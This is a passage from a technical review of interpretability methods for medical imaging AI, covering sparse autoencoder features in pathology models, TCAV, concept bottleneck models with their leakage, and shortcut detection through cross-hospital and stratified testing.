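S = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₅ log p₅)

With logarithms to base 10, S is 0 if a feature correlates with only one cell type and 0.70 if it correlates equally with all five. Feature 1736 scored 0.42 and the best number in the embedding scored 0.65, equivalent to correlating equally with 2.6 and 4.5 cell types. The score for feature 1736 understates its selectivity, because even weak correlations with other cell types raise S substantially. For example, a feature with a correlation of 0.70 for one cell type and 0.07 for each of the other four would score 0.43. However, S covers only these five cell types, so it would not detect whether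 a feature also responded to something else, such as a particular stain.

The cell counts came from PathExplore, another machine-learning model, rather than a pathologist. The correlations therefore measure how closely the features match another model's output on the same images. If PathExplore tends to count some other dark, round cell as a plasma cell, a feature that also responds to that cell will have a higher correlation because of the error.

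To see where these features arise, Le and colleagues trained a separate SAE on each of PLUTO's 12 layers. In layers 1 to 6, the features mostly tracked colour, such as the intensity and saturation of the stain. From layer 7 onwards, correlations with colour fell and those with cell counts rose. A feature for plasma cells first appeared in layer 10. In earlier layers, the feature that best matched plasma cells correlated more strongly with lymphocytes, perhaps because both have darkly stained nuclei. The last layers are therefore the best place to look for biomarkers in a network like this.

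By the final layer, the five features that best tracked cells had nearly the same average activation on images from one type of scanner as on images from the others. Le and colleagues conclude that the model becomes robust to scanners. This holds for those five features, but they were selected for tracking cells, and the rest of the dictionary looks different. Le and colleagues also examined the 100 patches that activated each feature most. For 47% of the features, all of these patches had immunohistochemical stains, which use antibodies to mark chosen proteins. For another 12%, all were H&E patches, and only 8% of the features had a mix of both. Other features responded to blur, tissue folds and surgical ink. The final embedding evidently still contains a lot of information about how the slide was prepared, and a classifier trained on it could use that information.

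Features that track biology can be similar to features that track artifacts. When Le and colleagues clustered the features by similarity, one cluster contained separate features for leftover brown stain, marker ink and macrophages blackened by carbon. All three involve dark pigment, but only the macrophages are part of the patient's tissue.

The plasma cell feature generalised to 484 slides of skin and head-and-neck tumours from a different archive. A second SAE, trained only on TCGA slides, also learned it. The correlation between the two versions was 0.96 for this feature and 0.91 for the carbon feature. This agreement is reassuring because retraining an SAE can produce a substantially different dictionary, but it covers only two of 3,072 features. *Evaluating the Utility of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting a Pathology Foundation Model*, a 2025 workshop version of the study, is slightly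 more cautious and calls for more work to make the features completely free of mixed meanings.

### Gene activity as an independent check

Transcript counts don't depend on anyone's reading of the image, so they avoid the problem of two networks making the same visual mistake. *A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models* (Vilars, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) uses these counts to test eight pathology foundation models and, for comparison, three models trained on everyday photographs. The benchmark contains 112,056 patches from 27 tissue sections across 13 organs. It defines 52 cell types by their marker genes, such as MZB1, JCHAIN and SDC1 for plasma cells.

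They trained a BatchTopK SAE on each model's embeddings without any gene data. They then sorted its features into 3,000 groups so that a model with a larger dictionary would not be more likely to find a match by chance. For each cell type, they looked for the group whose activation best followed the marker genes across the tissue.

A high correlation is not enough, because cells that live together produce similar maps. Suppose the maps of plasma cells and B cells have a correlation of 0.5, and a feature group has a correlation of 0.6 with the plasma cell map. Even if the group responds only to plasma cells, it should have a correlation of about 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 with the B cell map. If the actual figure is 0.4, the extra 0.1 suggests that the group also responds to B cells. Vilars and colleagues combine these excesses over all the other cell types measured on the same sections into an impurity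 U, the square root of their average square, and calculate

quality = correlation − 3U

If the excess were 0.1 for every other cell type, the quality in this example would be 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. Without the penalty, some feature groups were the best match for several cell types, so the 52 cell types shared 34 to 43 groups, depending on the model. With the penalty, the number of groups rose to 46–51.

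Some matches were very good. A group from the model Virchow2 tracked ovarian cancer cells with a correlation of 0.81, and groups from three models tracked the hormone-producing islets of the pancreas with correlations of 0.66 to 0.71. But the pathology models averaged only 0.02 to 0.04 for mast cells, one kind of natural killer cell and two other immune cell types. Immune cells were generally harder to match. Virchow, the top-ranked model, had an average quality of 0.23 for immune cells and 0.40 for the rest.

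This seems to conflict with the findings of Le and colleagues, whose best results were for plasma cells and lymphocytes, both immune cells. Patch size may partly explain the difference. Vilars and colleagues suspect that many immune cells are too small and scattered to have much influence on the embedding of a patch 120 micrometres across. The patches in the PathAI study were 56 micrometres across, with less than a quarter of the area. The studies also used different models and references, so nobody can yet say how much each factor contributes.

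Vilars and colleagues compared the feature groups with supervised probes on the 27 cell types that appeared in at least two sections. The probes correlated better with the marker genes, averaging 0.33 to 0.54 across the models, compared with 0.21 to 0.37 for the feature groups. The test was also harder for the probes, which were scored on sections absent from their training, while each feature group was chosen as the best match on the same patches used to score it. These results fit Peng and colleagues' advice to use a probe when the target is already known. There were exceptions, such as pancreatic islets, where the probes for the pathology models reached only 0.09 to 0.34, far below the best feature groups.

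Gene data are not a perfect reference either. Xenium measures a limited panel of genes, from about 280 to 5,000 in these sections. None of the panels included the main markers of fibroblasts, so fibroblasts, which had the weakest result in the PathAI study, could not be checked. Vilars and colleagues also dropped a set of genes meant to identify mesothelial cells, which line body cavities, because it tracked ovarian cancer instead. A pathologist reviewed the final maps against the slides.

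### PICASSO: drawing what a feature changes

Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, applied the method on a much larger scale and used it to examine trained classifiers. Their system, PICASSO, decomposes the 1,280-number embeddings of Virchow2 with a TopK SAE trained on more than 120 million TCGA patches from 32 cancer types. The SAE has 40,960 features, of which 30 are active for each patch. About 10,000 features are active on more than one patch in a thousand.

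The reconstructions explain over 80% of the variance in the embeddings. A figure like this is weak evidence on its own, as Wesp and colleagues' results with an untrained network showed. Kim and colleagues provide stronger evidence. When they replaced the original embeddings with the reconstructions, classifiers gave almost the same probabilities, so those classifiers make little use of the variance that the reconstructions miss.

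To name the features, two pathologists first looked at the patches that activated each one most strongly and described what the patches had in common. This often wasn't enough, because a patch of tumour contains many things that could be the common element. Kim and colleagues therefore built Emb2Img, a diffusion model, which generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. An embedding guides this process, instead of the written description used by better-known image generators. The researchers gradually increased one SAE feature, left the others unchanged, and generated a new picture after each increase. When they increased a feature for lymphocytes, for example, more lymphocytes appeared in the generated tissue.

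Abdulaal and colleagues showed this kind of check for only two X-ray features, but in PICASSO it is a routine part of naming features. The check can still mislead, because Emb2Img was trained on the same patches as the SAE. If two structures nearly always occur together in those patches, Emb2Img may draw both even when the feature responds to only one.

Kim and colleagues report that the pathologists recognised the features as meaningful, but do not describe a blinded test. *Histoscope*, an open-source tool for inspecting SAE features, was evaluated in a blinded test. Its developers trained a TopK SAE on embeddings of colorectal tissue and showed two pathologists panels of images for each feature. The pathologists judged 82% of the panels to have a single meaning, including all 50 that the tool had labelled that way. As in the naming test by Wesp and colleagues, the judges saw only images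 chosen for each feature.

### Auditing a tumour detector

Kim and colleagues examined whether a classifier uses these features. The classifier detects breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes and was trained on CAMELYON16, a set of 400 slides from two Dutch hospitals. The SAE had learned its features from TCGA, so the experiment also tested them on slides from another source.

They ranked the features with integrated gradients, a method for dividing up the credit for an output. It starts with every feature at zero and raises all of them together, in proportion, to their actual activations. The credit for feature i is

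creditᵢ = zᵢ × (average slope of the output with respect to zᵢ along the way)

Suppose the output is z₁ × z₂, with z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 3. The slope with respect to z₁ equals the current value of z₂, which rises from 0 to 3 and averages 1.5, so feature 1 gets a credit of 2 × 1.5 = 3. The slope with respect to z₂ averages 1, so feature 2 gets 3 × 1 = 3. The credits add up to the output, 6.

Kim and colleagues then took 1,000 images that the detector had classified as tumour and switched off features in order of credit. Switching off the top five changed the answer to "normal" in over 80% of the images. As a baseline, they switched off features in random order. This comparison is informative only if the random choices come from the 30 active features, because switching off an inactive feature has no effect.

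The detector therefore relies on these features, but whether it should depends on what they represent. The top feature responded to large cancer cells with enlarged nuclei, which pathologists also look for. The second responded to a mixture of lymphocytes and cancer cells, and when Kim and colleagues amplified it, the generated images showed more of both. This looks like feature composition, since lymph nodes are full of lymphocytes and a cancer cell there nearly always has some next to it.

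The gene data support both descriptions in broad terms. In 18,582 measured spots from four patients' samples, the cancer cell feature correlated most strongly with PIGR (0.49), a gene active in epithelial cells, where breast cancer starts. The mixed feature correlated with a standard B cell marker, MS4A1, and with candidate markers of breast cancer that has spread. However, a healthy lymph node contains very little epithelial tissue, so almost any feature that separates tumour from lymph node would correlate with epithelial genes. The correlations confirm that the cancer cell feature follows the tumour, but not that it responds to enlarged nuclei in particular.

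*Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (2026) takes a similar approach to prostate cancer, which pathologists grade by the shape and arrangement of its glands. It matches SAE features to structures that people have annotated, then switches off the named features and reports how the predicted grade changes. Starting from annotations makes the names easier to check but limits them to structures that someone has annotated.

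### Hobnail cells and EGFR mutations

Kim and colleagues' most ambitious result concerns EGFR, a gene that is mutated in some lung cancers. Patients whose tumours have the mutation may benefit from drugs called tyrosine kinase inhibitors. The standard test is gene sequencing, which takes two to three weeks and uses up tissue. Foundation models can predict the mutation from an ordinary H&E slide, but pathologists usually can't identify it by eye, so it is not obvious which features the models use.

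Kim and colleagues ranked the SAE features by their influence on a classifier that predicts the mutation. The two most influential features responded to hobnail cells, tumour cells that bulge into the hollow centre of a gland like the heads of nails. Across 530 patients, their correlations with the mutation were 0.189 and 0.330. Neither correlation is likely to be due to chance, but the features account for only about 4% and 11% of the variation, so a doctor could not use either one alone to decide who has the mutation.

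The generated images showed a difference between the two features that was hard to see in real patches. Increasing the feature with the weaker correlation added hobnail glands and the supporting tissue around them, while increasing the other mainly changed the lining of the glands, making its cells longer and darker.

The gene measurements fit this difference. The broader feature correlated most strongly with CXCR4 (0.45), an immune-related gene, and less strongly with EGFR (0.29). Its associated genes were also enriched for T cell activation, so "hobnail" is probably too narrow a name. The gland-lining feature correlated with genes linked to epithelial cells, including ACE2 and PROX1 (both 0.41). These correlations come from 7,505 spots in only two patients. They can show which genes are active near hobnail cells in those two tumours, but two patients are too few to establish whether the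 pattern is typical of tumours with the mutation.

The pathology literature had already linked hobnail morphology to EGFR mutations before Kim and colleagues described it as a previously unrecognised biomarker. *Is the epidermal growth factor receptor status in lung cancers reflected in clinicopathologic features?* (2010), a review of published studies, found a significant association between EGFR mutations and hobnail cells, and concluded that these cells, along with two other tissue features, were good predictors of the mutation. *EGFR mutation is specific for terminal respiratory unit type adenocarcinoma* (2005) had linked the mutation to a type of lung cancer with a distinctive cell shape.

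The finding is therefore a rediscovery, like the wing traits that Beattie and colleagues recovered from butterfly photographs. This makes it more convincing in one respect, because the SAE had no mutation labels, yet the features that mattered most to the classifier matched a sign that pathologists had reported independently. The features are therefore unlikely to be an artifact of one hospital's slides. However, the finding does not show that the method can identify a biomarker that people had missed. The distinction between the two features may be new, but it has the least evidence behind it.

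The correlations with the mutation need confirmation too. The mutation classifier was trained on TCGA lung slides, and Kim and colleagues calculated the correlations on the same cohort. They also chose the two features for their influence on that classifier, so the correlations may be somewhat too high. They say the hobnail finding needs validation in independent groups of patients before it is used in care.

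### Blood cells and leukaemia subtypes

In *CytoSAE*, Dasdelen, Lim and colleagues (2025) extended the approach from tissue to single blood cells. They trained an SAE with 49,152 features on 41,906 single-cell images, using embeddings from a foundation model for blood. The SAE works on small patches within each image, so a feature can pick out part of a cell, such as the granules in one kind of white blood cell. The feature for these granules also highlighted them in images from other datasets, including one of bone marrow.

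To link the features to genetics, Dasdelen and colleagues used blood images from 189 people who were either healthy or had one of four genetic subtypes of acute myeloid leukaemia. They counted how often each feature was active in a person's cells and called the list of counts a barcode. A linear classifier trained on the barcodes reached an F1 score of 0.83, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. This was similar to an existing deep-learning system, so the features kept most of the information needed to tell the subtypes apart.

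They then compared two subtypes and selected the 50 features that most favoured each one. Experts judged whether each feature showed something characteristic of its subtype. For the subtype with a fusion of the genes CBFB and MYH11, 32 of the 50 did, mostly by showing large immature cells with segmented nuclei and small cavities. For the subtype with a fusion of PML and RARA, only 10 did. The other 58 features differed between the two groups of patients, but the experts did not recognise them as signs of either subtype. They could be signs of disease that nobody has described, differences in how the samples were prepared, or chance differences between small groups of patients.

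## Second view: start from concepts clinicians already use

The second view is that researchers should test a classifier for signs clinicians already have names for, instead of interpreting whatever an SAE returns. Radiologists describe the margin and orientation of a breast lesion in a standard vocabulary called BI-RADS, and dermatologists score moles against a seven-point checklist. Pathologists look for patterns such as dead tissue and dividing cells, as Innani, You and colleagues (2026) note in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*. A named sign comes with a definition and labelled examples, so researchers can decide in advance what would count as a negative result. Clinicians may also prefer explanations that use these signs. *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust*, a study of skin lesions, cites evidence that people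 generally prefer concept-based explanations to heatmaps.

The simplest test is a linear probe, which looks for a direction in the embedding that predicts the sign. If the probe works on new images, the embedding contains the information. In *Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks*, Tushar, Adamo and Rubin (2026) trained probes to predict eight attributes that radiologists rate in lung nodules, such as spiculation (spiky edges). One of their two foundation models produces 4,096 numbers per nodule, and they had only 2,610 nodules, so a probe could nearly memorise the ratings. It explained about 98% of the variation in ratings among the training nodules, but on held-out nodules it explained only 24% for the best attribute they report and close to zero for calcification.

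### Testing with concept activation vectors

A probe does not show whether the diagnosis responds to the sign. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, added that step in a method called testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. It works as follows:

1. Collect images that show the concept, such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels of the retina), and a set of random images.
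2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the concept images, is the concept vector v.
4. Take images from the class of interest, such as severe retinopathy. For each image x, calculate how fast the class score h rises as the activations move along v. This is the directional derivative S(x) = ∇h(x) · v, where the gradient ∇h(x) lists the slope of the score with respect to each activation.
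5. Report the share of images for which S is positive. This is the TCAV score.

Any set of images, even a random one, produces a vector, so the score needs a statistical test. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues repeated the procedure with different random images, typically 500 times, and kept a concept only if its average score differed significantly from 0.5. *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* (2024) used 20 sets of negative images per concept.

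Suppose a layer has only two neurons. The concept images have average activations of (5, 4), the random images average (1, 1), and both groups are equally spread out in every direction. The best boundary crosses the line between the two averages at right angles, so the concept vector points along (4, 3), which is (0.8, 0.6) when scaled to length 1. Let the class score be

h = a₁ − a₂²/2

Its slopes are 1 and −a₂, so S = 0.8 − 0.6a₂. If four images of the class have a₂ values of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2, their sensitivities are 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and −0.4. Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. TCAV uses only the sign, so a sensitivity of 0.2 counts as much as one of 0.8.

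### Where the network and the doctor disagreed

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). At level 4, the signs doctors use had high scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one. At level 1, microaneurysms scored high, as expected, but so did a kind of aneurysm that is more common at level 2.

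The network also often graded level 1 eyes as level 2, which fits this result. The study's consulting doctor said she would like the model to give these aneurysms less weight at level 1. TCAV provides no way to make that change, and the study did not test whether it would correct the grades. The explanation is plausible, but it depends on one network and one doctor.

### Testing TCAV against known answers

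Nobody knows for certain which signs a retinopathy classifier uses, so a TCAV result that looks reasonable could still be wrong. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, avoided this problem by training 16 classifiers to detect one skin sign each, such as abnormal blood vessels. TCAV should rank that sign first, and it did for 11 of the 12 convolutional networks but for none of the four vision transformers.

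The scores were also unstable. When Rahman and colleagues retrained the same type of network from a different random start, the two rankings of concepts had an average correlation of only 0.32. They also trained a classifier on shuffled melanoma labels, so it could not learn anything real about melanoma. Its largest TCAV effect was still 83% of the typical figure for the real melanoma classifiers. They ran TCAV on only one such classifier, but the result suggests that TCAV can give a strong score even when a classifier has learned nothing relevant.

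The choice of layer causes part of the problem. After the last block of a ResNet-50, only averaging and the final linear layer remain, so the slopes are the same for every image and the TCAV score must be exactly 0 or 1. Suppose the slopes are 0.7 and −0.9. The concept vector (0.8, 0.6) gives S = 0.56 − 0.54 = 0.02, and a TCAV score of 1. If a new set of random images turns the vector by two degrees, to (0.78, 0.63), S becomes −0.02 and the score drops to 0. In the melanoma study, 95.8% of the scores were exactly 0 or 1 with the default settings of Captum, a software library that includes TCAV.

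*α-TCAV* (2026) also notes that counting only signs can make the score highly variable. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) reports that the score may depend strongly on which non-concept images the researcher chooses. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to average the scores from several random sets of such images. Averaging reduces the noise but does not help if the concept images themselves are misleading.

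These classifiers can easily mislead when signs occur together. Rahman and colleagues built one from images with high and low predicted scores for blue-whitish veil, a hazy area over a mole. Almost every image had a veil score near zero, so the two groups differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in veil but by 1.22 in blood vessels. The classifier probably learned mostly about the vessels. TCAV still identified it as a veil classifier, because the example images for "veil" were chosen using the same scores and had the same imbalance.

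Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues expected related concepts to have similar vectors, so they proposed training the separator on one concept against the other instead of against random images. In the retina, for example, this would give a direction from microaneurysms towards the other aneurysms. This method works only if the researcher has thought of the competing concept. Rahman and colleagues instead paired images that differed in one sign but matched closely on the other six. Finding enough pairs is difficult. With a second set of labels, one of the four signs had only 37 training pairs, fewer than the 50 they required.

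### Concepts that come in degrees

Dividing images into those with and without a concept makes little sense for a measurement such as nucleus size. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, replaced the separator with a linear regression. They measured a quantity c in each image, such as the average area of the nuclei, and found the vector v for which v · z best predicts c from the activations z. This regression concept vector points in the direction in which the predicted area rises fastest. They then calculated the directional derivatives S as in TCAV, but summarised them with a score that takes their size into account:

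Br = R² × (mean of S ÷ standard deviation of S)

R² is the share of the variation in c that the regression explains. The four sensitivities in the earlier example have a mean of 0.275 and a standard deviation of 0.44, so an R² of 0.5 would give a Br of 0.31. The last step divides every concept's Br by the largest absolute Br, so the scores fall between −1 and 1.

The classifier in this study detected breast cancer in lymph node tissue, and nuclear texture influenced its output most. Higher contrast inside the nuclei pushed the output towards "tumour" (Br = 0.25), while greater similarity between neighbouring pixels pushed it away (Br = −1). The results for nucleus area also differed significantly from those for a random direction, but the results for nucleus elongation did not. These results broadly agree with pathologists' practice of treating unusually dark nuclei as a sign of abnormality.

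However, Graziani and colleagues appear to have calculated R² on the same 300 patches they used to fit the vectors. The 2026 lung nodule probes are essentially regression concept vectors too, and their drop from 98% to 24% or less shows how misleading such a figure can be.

### Matching channels to outlined regions

Network dissection starts from the network's own channels instead of fitting new directions. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, describe it as a way to label individual units with concepts such as colours, materials and objects. For each channel, researchers set a threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed and mark the part of each image above it. They then compare this region with one that a person has outlined, using the intersection over union:

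IoU = area in both regions ÷ area in at least one of them

*Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (Khakzar, Musatian and colleagues, 2021) applied this to chest X-ray classifiers and counted a channel as a concept detector if its IoU exceeded 0.04. This is a low threshold, since two regions of 100 pixels each need to share only eight. A classifier trained with extra weight on rare findings had 100 detectors, compared with 65 for an otherwise similar one, but was no more accurate.

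*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) notes that even the best examples in the original work on photographs had an IoU of at most 30%. It also objects that a match in location does not show whether removing the channel would change the output.

*An Interactive Interpretability System for Breast Cancer Screening with Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the shortage of outlined images is another obstacle in medicine. In *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification* (2018), experts looked at the image patches that activated each unit most and identified what the unit responded to. Nakka's 2025 comparison of SAE features with boxes around calcifications builds on dissection, and its low overlaps show that the matching problem remains.

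### Building the concepts into the network

Concept bottleneck models do not search a finished network for clinical signs. They have to predict the signs first and then make the diagnosis from those predictions alone:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here x is the image, ĉ is the list of predicted signs and ŷ is the diagnosis. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this on 36,369 knee X-rays from people at risk of osteoarthritis. The network predicted ten signs, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and then a severity grade from 0 to 3. They trained it in three ways. In independent training, f learns from the radiologists' values for the signs, and in sequential training it learns from g's predictions. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising

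loss = error in the grade + λ × error in the signs

The joint and sequential versions predicted the grade with a root mean square error of 0.418, slightly better than the 0.441 of a standard network. The bottleneck also predicted the signs more accurately than linear probes on the standard network did, with an error of about 0.53 compared with 0.68. If developers know which signs matter, training the network on them therefore seems better than looking for them afterwards.

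Knee X-rays are a favourable case, though, because radiologists use these same signs to assign the grade. For lung nodules, a harder case, Tushar and colleagues built a bottleneck from eight radiological attributes plus nodule size and tested it on patients from another hospital. Its AUROC for cancer was 0.72 or 0.73, depending on the foundation model, which was no higher than the 0.73 from nodule size alone. The bottlenecks beat probes on the raw embeddings, which reached 0.60 and 0.67, but those probes did not receive the nodule's size.

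A model may also predict a sign correctly from the wrong part of the image. Tonmoy, Che and colleagues (2026) found in *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models for Trustworthy Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* that only 15% of an ordinary bottleneck's activation for signs such as shape and margin fell inside the lesion. Penalising activation elsewhere during training raised the share to 82%, which is less surprising because the training directly rewarded it. The AUROC for the diagnosis rose from 0.869 to 0.892, a small change given how much the results varied between test groups.

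### Correcting a concept by hand

With a bottleneck, a doctor who disagrees with a predicted sign can change it and see the new diagnosis. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted signs with the radiologists' values. Correcting two signs reduced the error in the knee grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

Corrections can also do harm. Suppose the severity is the sum of two signs, each with a true value of 1, and the network predicts 1.5 and 0.5. The total of 2 is right because the errors cancel, but correcting only the first sign changes it to 1.5. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, measured such effects on three sets of breast ultrasound images. They averaged the increases in prediction error that corrections caused (harm, H) separately from the decreases (useful gain, G), so that

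error after correction = error before correction + H − G

One training method, designed to limit the worst outcome of a correction, reduced harm but reduced benefit even more in all 21 comparisons. Developers who compared models only on harm would have chosen the less helpful one.

### Leakage

Leakage undermines the main appeal of a bottleneck, which is that the diagnosis depends only on named signs. The score for "bone spur" is usually a number such as 0.83 rather than a yes or no, and joint training can lead the model to encode other information about the severity in the exact value.

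*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) showed this on the same knee data by comparing bottlenecks trained with a single sign to a model that received the radiologists' actual value for that sign. The table gives the error in the predicted grade for two of the ten signs, and for all ten together.

| Model | Sign 1 only | Sign 10 only | All ten signs |
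|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' values | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Independent | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Sequential | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Joint | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.42 |

With only sign 10, the joint model did almost as well as with all ten, and far better than is possible from the sign's true value alone. Its score for sign 10 must therefore contain much other information about the X-ray. A shortcut could influence the diagnosis in the same way, through a score labelled as a clinical sign.

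*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) divides leakage into extra information about the diagnosis and extra information about other concepts. *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measured both kinds in models that diagnose a severe form of lung failure. It notes that leakage between concepts creates redundant routes to the diagnosis, which can therefore be accurate even when individual concepts are poor. This may explain a result in *Interpretable polyp classification via end-to-end Concept Bottleneck Models with vision-language concept alignment*, where setting any single concept to zero changed the F1 score by less than one percentage point. The study compares this to how endoscopists weigh several features at once, but redundant or leaky concepts would produce the same pattern.

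Rounding each score to 0 or 1 removes much of the leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used artificial data in which the concepts had no bearing on the answer. Accuracy was high with unrounded scores but fell to about 50%, the level of guessing, after rounding. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) suggests that rounding may not always remove all the leakage.

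*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that restricting a model to its concepts can make it substantially less accurate. That loss of accuracy is a good reason to tolerate leakage if the concepts are only meant to help with a prediction, but not if the bottleneck is supposed to guarantee that no shortcut influences the diagnosis.

### Expert time and signs missing from the list

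All of these methods need labels. For Lai and colleagues' ultrasound images, two specialists with eight and nine years of experience independently described each lesion in six categories, and a third with 16 years of experience settled every disagreement. The survey *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* suggests that the need to supply examples may be why medical researchers have made little use of concept-based explanations.

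Concept-based methods sometimes need less labelled data than they appear to. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues obtained a sensible TCAV result for one class of everyday photographs with 30 pictures per concept. On knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues found that a concept bottleneck model trained on a quarter of the images matched a standard network trained on all of them, so labelling clinical signs can partly make up for having fewer patients.

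Concepts can also be taken from captions, which requires less work. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (2026) extracted 989 concepts from the captions of about a million pathology images, whereas earlier studies typically used a few dozen chosen by hand. A model trained on matching images and text converts each concept's name into a vector, so nobody has to label examples. But the vector depends on what that model learned from captions, and if captions usually mention two signs together, the vectors for those signs may be hard to tell apart.

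A longer list also makes it less likely that an important sign is missing, but a caption is unlikely to mention a hospital's metal token or the noise of a particular scanner. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* proposes using leakage as a warning. If unrounded concept scores predict the diagnosis much better than rounded ones, the list may not contain the right concepts. The missing information could be a sign of disease or a shortcut, and we can't tell which from the size of the gap.

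## Third view: find shortcuts by testing the classifier from outside

The third view is that researchers should measure the failures shortcuts cause directly, by finding or making images without the suspected cue and checking whether the classifier's predictions still hold. For example, a patient who comes to an emergency department with a collapsed lung doesn't have a chest drain yet, so a classifier that relies on drains may miss that patient. The harm is the same whichever component of the classifier responds to drains. Testing this way takes only images and the classifier's outputs, so a hospital could test a commercial product without access to its weights. The results are also easy to act on, because they can give the share of patients missed instead of the name of an SAE feature.

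### Testing at another hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018) describes the pneumonia classifier mentioned earlier, which used the hospital as a shortcut. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained it on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital. It had an AUROC of 0.931 on new patients from these two hospitals, but only 0.815 on patients from a third source, in Indiana.

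The first figure depends heavily on the difference in pneumonia rates between the two hospitals. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. About 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other X-rays came from the NIH. A program that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would therefore have a sensitivity of about 0.91 and a specificity of about 0.80. For a ranking with only two levels, AUROC is the average of these, or about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tested this rule and got 0.861. When they tested the real network on each hospital separately, its AUROC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

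Zech and colleagues trained a second network to recognise the hospital, and it was right for over 99.9% of the X-rays from both hospitals. Covering the metal token would not have solved the problem, because the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from each of 36 regions, on average, out of the 49 in an NIH X-ray.

Using data from a single hospital doesn't rule out shortcuts either. Within Mount Sinai, a network separated portable X-rays of ward patients from those of emergency patients without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's X-rays had inverted colours. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

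The test at Indiana doesn't show why performance dropped there. Mount Sinai's labels counted X-rays as positive even when the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, and most of its patients were too ill to travel to the radiology department, whereas all of Indiana's were outpatients. Indiana also had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the pooled network's AUROC there could plausibly be anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885. A network with a large drop can still outperform others at the new hospital. Networks trained on data from the NIH or Mount Sinai alone showed no significant drop at Indiana, but their AUROCs there were 0.725 and 0.756, lower than the pooled network's 0.815.

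Zech and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment. They drew samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals while keeping the overall rate at 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUROC at the same two hospitals | AUROC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
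| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital predicted the diagnosis more strongly, the network did better at the original hospitals and worse at Indiana. This is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than the original drop, because the samples were designed to differ only in the pneumonia rates.

Differences like these can make even implausible targets look predictable. In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided refried beans or beer, with AUROCs of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. The anatomy of a knee is not a plausible sign of either habit, so the networks must have used something else that varied with diet. InDepthNH's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*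 names possible cues such as X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site, and reports that attempts to remove them had little success because the networks learned other patterns instead. If the target were a plausible candidate biomarker, an AUROC of 0.73 would look like a modest success. Training a network on an implausible target from the same dataset is therefore a useful check on how well such cues alone can predict.

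### Comparing patients with and without the cue

A stratified test scores patients with and without the cue separately, so it can detect the reliance on chest drains that an external test may miss. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain, and a classifier finds 95% of those patients but only 30% of the others:

| Group | Patients | Sensitivity | Patients found |
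|---|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 80 | 95% | 76 |
| Without a drain | 20 | 30% | 6 |
| All | 100 | 82% | 82 |

A sensitivity of 82% looks respectable, but the classifier misses 14 of the 20 patients who have not been treated.

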